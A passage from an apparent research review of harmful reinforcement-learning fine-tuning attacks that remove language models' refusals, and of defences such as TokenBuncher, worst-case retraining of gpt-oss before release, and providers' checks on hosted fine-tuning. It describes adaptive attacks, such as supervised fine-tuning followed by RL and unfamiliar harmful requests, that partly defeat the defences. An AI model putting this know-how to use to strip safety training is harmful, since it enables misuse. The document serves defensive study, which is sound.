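| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 45.8–47.8 | 0.0–0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT | 70.0–79.9 | 0.0–1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 42.8–45.5 | 0.0–1.3 |
| Ministral-8B, StrongREJECT | 80.8–86.3 | 0.0–1.9 |
| Ministral-8B, HarmBench | 50.8–56.5 | 0.0–1.0 |

In the worst result, the model gave harmful answers to six of 313 requests (1.9%). The results were consistent across algorithms, which supports the theory because it does not depend on how an algorithm calculates the advantage.

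The paper's headline averages do not match these results, and they understate both the remaining harm and the reduction. The paper reports an average harmful score of 0.28% for the protected models, but their 24 published scores average 0.60%. It also describes the reduction as 52.4%. The published scores for the unprotected models average 62.9%, so the reduction is about 62 percentage points, or 99% of the original rate.

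The second judge, which rates how useful a response would be to the attacker, gave the protected models an average of 0.94 out of 10, although the paper's text gives 0.84. The unprotected models averaged about 9.1. The least reassuring ratings were for the protected Qwen2.5-3B on HarmBench, which rose from 1.3 before the attack to between 2.3 and 2.6 under three of the four algorithms. But the original model had scored 4.0 without any attack, so the protected model was still safer.

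On WMDP-evil, the protected models scored between 3% and 11% after the attacks, compared with 41% to 65% for the unprotected ones. Every protected model scored lower after the attack than before it. The protected models' scores after the attacks are well below what random guessing would achieve, so they are better evidence that the models did not give usable answers than that they had lost the knowledge.

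In the main test, the attacker's requests came from the same part of BeaverTails as the defender's. This favours the defender because the two sets were similar in style and may have overlapped.

### Costs to ordinary use

TokenBuncher changed the models' ordinary abilities very little before any attack. The table gives each score in per cent, first without the defence and then with it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
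|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 → 82.8 | 89.4 → 87.6 | 73.0 → 72.0 |
| MATH | 65.4 → 62.8 | 70.4 → 72.8 | 52.0 → 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.9 → 43.3 | 57.2 → 56.1 | 42.6 → 43.8 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 90.8 → 88.4 | 98.4 → 96.0 | 96.8 → 93.6 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | 18.0 → 2.0 | 30.0 → 9.5 | 33.0 → 1.5 |

The first three tests show both small gains and small losses. Feng and colleagues report an average relative loss of 0.3%, which matches the published scores. Refusals changed more consistently. All three models answered far fewer unsafe prompts, but they also refused slightly more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Ministral-8B's refusals of harmless prompts doubled, from 3.2% to 6.4%. This drawback is modest compared with those of the older defences.

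A method that reduces variety in responses could harm creative writing. On creativity tasks scored for elaboration, flexibility, fluency and originality, no score fell by more than 0.09, and most of the original scores were above 4. The entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to these tasks also stayed close to the original. The KL reward seems to have kept the method from affecting responses to ordinary prompts.

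A protected model also has to remain trainable for legitimate purposes. Feng and colleagues trained a protected Qwen2.5-3B on a numbers game with SFT and on school mathematics with RL, and it improved about as fast as the unprotected version. They also trained it on human preferences with DPO. They then ran harmful RL on each of the three resulting models, and none gave harmful answers to more than 0.64% of requests on either benchmark. Ordinary training had not removed the protection, although they tested only one small model and each round of training was fairly short.

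These tests do not cover RL meant to improve a model's responses on dangerous subjects, where the defence is most likely to get in the way. The theorem applies whatever the reward, so low entropy on those subjects should hinder this training too. For example, a health service might want to train a model to answer questions about self-harm with better advice instead of a stock refusal. It could find that the model barely learns, or that training amplifies the noise. Supervised training would avoid the lack of variation, but it has not been tested for this purpose on a protected model.

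### A larger model and a reasoning model

Feng and colleagues also tested TokenBuncher on Qwen2.5-14B and on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, against GRPO attacks only. The protected 14B model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of StrongREJECT requests after the attack, compared with 79% for the unprotected version. Its MATH score rose slightly with the defence and its GSM8K score fell by about two points.

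The distilled reasoning model began with much weaker refusals, giving harmful answers to 37% of StrongREJECT requests before any attack and 70% afterwards. With TokenBuncher, the rate was 12.1% before the attack and 12.5% afterwards, while the HarmBench rate went from 12.5% to 11.5%. The attack had almost no effect on the protected model, but that model still gave harmful answers to about one request in eight.

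This is to be expected from a reward for certainty. If a model usually answers a request harmfully, lowering its entropy may entrench that answer. TokenBuncher made the reasoning model safer overall, probably because refusals were often its most predictable responses. But it cannot replace missing safety training, so a developer would first have to train the model to refuse reliably.

With the defence, the model's score rose from 81.4% to 82.8% on MATH and from 74.0% to 75.8% on GSM8K. This is encouraging, because a method that made all reasoning more rigid would probably have lowered those scores. The attacker's scorer evaluated only the final answer. The experiment did not test a scorer that also evaluated the chain of thought and so had more text in which to find differences.

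### Attacks designed around the defence

An attacker who knows about TokenBuncher can adapt to it. Feng and colleagues tried longer training, different sampling methods, harmful requests hidden among ordinary ones, and an objective designed to counteract the loss of entropy. Most attacks left the harmful rate at about 2% or less, and none raised it above about 3%.

Low entropy alone is not enough against an attacker who knows how the defence works. When the defence used only the entropy reward, the attack on entropy restored the StrongREJECT rate to 72%. With the Token Noiser added, the rate was 1.6%, and the model also lost much of its ability in mathematics.

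A more serious problem arose when the attack used harmful requests very unlike those in the defender's data. The protected Qwen2.5-7B model then gave harmful answers to about 14% of test requests, and the second judge's average score on HarmBench rose to 5.3 out of 10, above the original model's 4.2 before any attack. Moderate changes in wording had not caused this, so the defence does generalise to some extent.

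Feng and colleagues then added a tenth of the unfamiliar requests to the defender's data and trained for another 100 steps, after which the rate fell to 0.5% or less. A developer can therefore fix a known weakness with a little more data and training. Because the extra requests came from the same set that the attacker used, the experiment did not test whether the defense would hold against another unfamiliar style. A provider that hosts a model can keep adding data as new attacks appear, but a developer who releases the weights has to anticipate them.

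An attacker can also begin with some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful examples, which the entropy bound does not cover. A model that is certain to refuse gives a compliant response very little probability, so training on an example of one produces a large gradient. In Feng and colleagues' tests, SFT followed by RL could make the protected model harmful again, but its mathematical ability fell substantially.

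This still hinders attackers, who have to obtain harmful answers and end up with a less capable model. That model may still be dangerous, depending on the task, since many harmful requests don't require strong mathematical ability. Feng and colleagues say that TokenBuncher should not be seen as a "silver bullet".

Defences of this type have often done poorly in independent tests. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that modify models, includes Booster, T-Vaccine and other defences designed mainly to resist supervised fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences and tested six under longer supervised attacks. In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful after the attack than at release, although some attacks also damaged its general ability.

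Zloczower and colleagues did not test TokenBuncher or run any RL attacks, so their results do not show that it would fail, though they do show that whether a defence holds can depend heavily on who chooses the length of the attack. TokenBuncher withstood RL attacks five times as long as the standard one, but its designers also designed those attacks.

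## What can developers check before release or during hosted training?

Developers can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, so they have to estimate beforehand what harmful training could do. A company that hosts fine-tuning can keep checking by inspecting the customer's requests, the sampled responses, the finished model and sometimes the scorer. OpenAI has published a detailed worst-case test of an open-weight model. It also describes several checks on hosted training, but gives no figures for how many harmful jobs they miss.

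### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that this overlooks determined attackers, who will retrain the model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, they therefore retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured how capable it became. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

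Wallace and colleagues also used harmful RL, rewarding a model for compliance. After this training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its ability on science tests such as GPQA. It is about six times the size of the largest model that Russinovich and colleagues attacked, so the result extends the evidence that harmful RL can preserve reasoning ability. The result does not show that RL does less damage than SFT, because Wallace and colleagues did not use SFT to remove the refusals for comparison.

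They compared the retrained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's proprietary o3. The comparison with the open-weight models shows how much a release would add to what attackers already have. The comparison with o3 gives a rough measure of absolute danger, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

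### What the retrained model could do

These are the biology results for the retrained gpt-oss-120b:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
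| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab protocols) | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four external tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

Most of these tests use harmless questions that stand in for difficult steps in dangerous work. The questions in Gryphon Free Response are more directly about the threats, and the released model scored zero because it refused to answer them. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues say the model improved in biology mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

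The training improved the model's cybersecurity performance very little. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems, and longer exercises on simulated networks. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly but within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed a network exercise without hints.

The original gpt-oss never refused these cybersecurity tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. The contrast with biology fits the view that harmful RL mainly exposes abilities a model already has.

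### From the test to the release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either domain, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training tools. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

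*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* probably overstates the danger that gpt-oss added relative to other open-weight models, because the researchers did not retrain those models or give them the same tools. Its comparison with the High threshold could understate the danger. The result shows only that one team did not reach the threshold with its own data and methods, and the researchers acknowledge that larger training sets and better tools might have taken the model further. An attacker can also try again years later with better methods.

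Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases scores two points higher than the best model before it, no single release looks like a major advance, but together they raise the highest score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as the difference from existing models.

### Later open-weight releases

Thinking Machines released Inkling, another open-weight model, on July 15, 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it trained variants of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous tasks. It reports that the variants gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

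Thinking Machines gives no scores, and its training, as described, aimed only at compliance, whereas OpenAI also trained for skill in the dangerous subjects. The company does conclude that developers cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

Meta chose not to run such a test on Code World Model, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, because one expert can publish a retrained model for everyone else to download, as people have done with abliterated models.

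The omission of malicious fine-tuning also makes Meta's cybersecurity scores harder to interpret. The tested models sometimes described how to solve a challenge in general terms without attempting it, which Meta thinks may be an effect of safety training. Testing a version trained to comply would show whether the models lacked the skill or had it but didn't use it. Meta says it plans to include malicious fine-tuning in future reports.

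A developer might also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that harmful RL has less to expose. OpenAI used about half as much biology-related data to pre-train gpt-oss as it did for o4-mini, yet the two models performed similarly on biology tests once both had been trained to comply. Thinking Machines cites more promising early results from filtering out whole documents about dangerous subjects. Both findings could be right, because removing half the data may still leave most of the facts in the remaining half. Filtering also helps less if the attacker's model can search the web.

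### Hosted services and their stated checks

OpenAI is closing its reinforcement fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, lists o4-mini as the only supported model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, that model and its fine-tuned versions were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. If they did, customers had no supported model left to train in the months before the January cutoff.

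The guide describes several automated checks. OpenAI screens the training and test data when a customer starts a job. After training, it tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many responses in any category fail. Customers can pause a job and use the partly trained model, which OpenAI screens in the same way as a finished one. The guide does not give the pass thresholds or the rates at which these checks miss harmful models and block harmless ones.

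OpenAI also limited the service to verified organisations at launch, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* adds that customers could not use human graders or other companies' models to score responses. OpenAI can therefore inspect the scorer, although the guide's section on safety checks does not mention such inspections.

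AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock in December 2025, starting with Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite (*Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains*, 2025). AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* also lists Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B, which researchers have already attacked with harmful RL. AWS promises to keep customers' data within its secure environment, which protects confidentiality but doesn't show how AWS would recognise a harmful job. Bedrock generates the responses and runs the GRPO training itself, so AWS should have much of what it would need to check for one.

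Thinking Machines' Tinker service gives customers more control because they can supply their own data and write their own training loops. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to monitor what customers do, but don't require it to, and allow it to suspend their access immediately. Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning is safer than releasing weights because the provider keeps these powers.

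However, under the same terms the company may let customers download retrained versions of certain open models, and it loses those powers over any downloaded model. The original weights of those models were already public, so Tinker mainly saves an attacker from having to run the training hardware.

Microsoft still offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's proprietary models through its Foundry platform, even as OpenAI closes its own service. In May 2026, Microsoft announced "gated GA" for GPT-5, apparently meaning general availability for approved customers. According to Microsoft's March 2025 documentation for Azure fine-tuning, the company rejects training data that contains harmful content above a set severity, then tests the trained model before customers can deploy it. This documentation predates the GPT-5 service and may not cover reinforcement fine-tuning.

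### What each check can catch

Screening the prompts can stop a job full of openly harmful requests before training starts, but it could easily miss a single mildly harmful one. It can also stop innocent jobs. Bedrock customers can train on logs of earlier requests, according to AWS's *Prepare data for Amazon Nova models*, and those logs may contain harmful requests that other people sent. In a forum post titled *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that Azure had rejected an organisation's data for training a classifier because of violent content. This is only one customer's account, so we can't tell from it how often such errors happen.

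Reviewing the scorer would give better evidence of intent, because the reward determines which behavior training reinforces. A provider could read the scorer's code or instructions. It could also give the scorer a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request and see which scores higher.

When the scorer runs on the customer's computers, as it can on Tinker, the provider could still compare the scores with its own safety classifier's labels. Suppose that, on harmful requests, 900 refusals score 0.1 on average and 100 compliant responses score 0.8. The reward clearly favours compliance, and the provider can see this without inspecting the scorer's code. Cho and colleagues use the same relationship between safety and reward to predict how training will change a model. A provider would have to test this on real jobs to learn how often a benign reward for helpfulness produces the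 same pattern.

A provider can also sample the model's responses during training. OpenAI already records prompts, responses and scores at regular intervals so that customers can follow their jobs. If 5% of the responses are harmful, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Regular sampling could let the provider stop an attack before the model has lost most of its refusals. The provider still needs a classifier that can tell harmful answers from garbled ones.

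Testing the finished model is useful because the provider doesn't have to guess the customer's intentions. Testing should easily catch a loss of safety as broad as GPT-OSS-20B's after training on a single request. Small changes, or changes confined to a subject the test leaves out, are harder to detect. If an unsafe hosted model passes, the provider can still withdraw it later.

OpenAI already uses data screening and a final evaluation, but the tests of scorers and sampled responses described here are only proposals. Error rates would help in judging any of these checks, because harmful jobs are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful, and a check catches 90% of them but flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 harmful jobs and about 200 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 20 flagged jobs would be harmful. Blocking a job only when two checks both flag it would reduce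 false alarms but let more harmful jobs through.

### Testing a model after adapting it

Microsoft advises teams that adapt a model to run safety evaluations alongside their usual capability benchmarks, because a small amount of training data can change a model's safety without affecting its usefulness. For example, a team that checked only Qwen2.5-7B's school mathematics score after Feng and colleagues' attack would not have noticed a problem.

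The advice also applies to teams that use only harmless data, because some of Cho and colleagues' models became less safe after RL on mathematics or code. To detect this change, a team needs to give the model the same harmful requests before and after training, since some models comply with many of them from the start. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the model has started to refuse too much. Someone should also read a sample of the responses instead of relying only on an automated judge.
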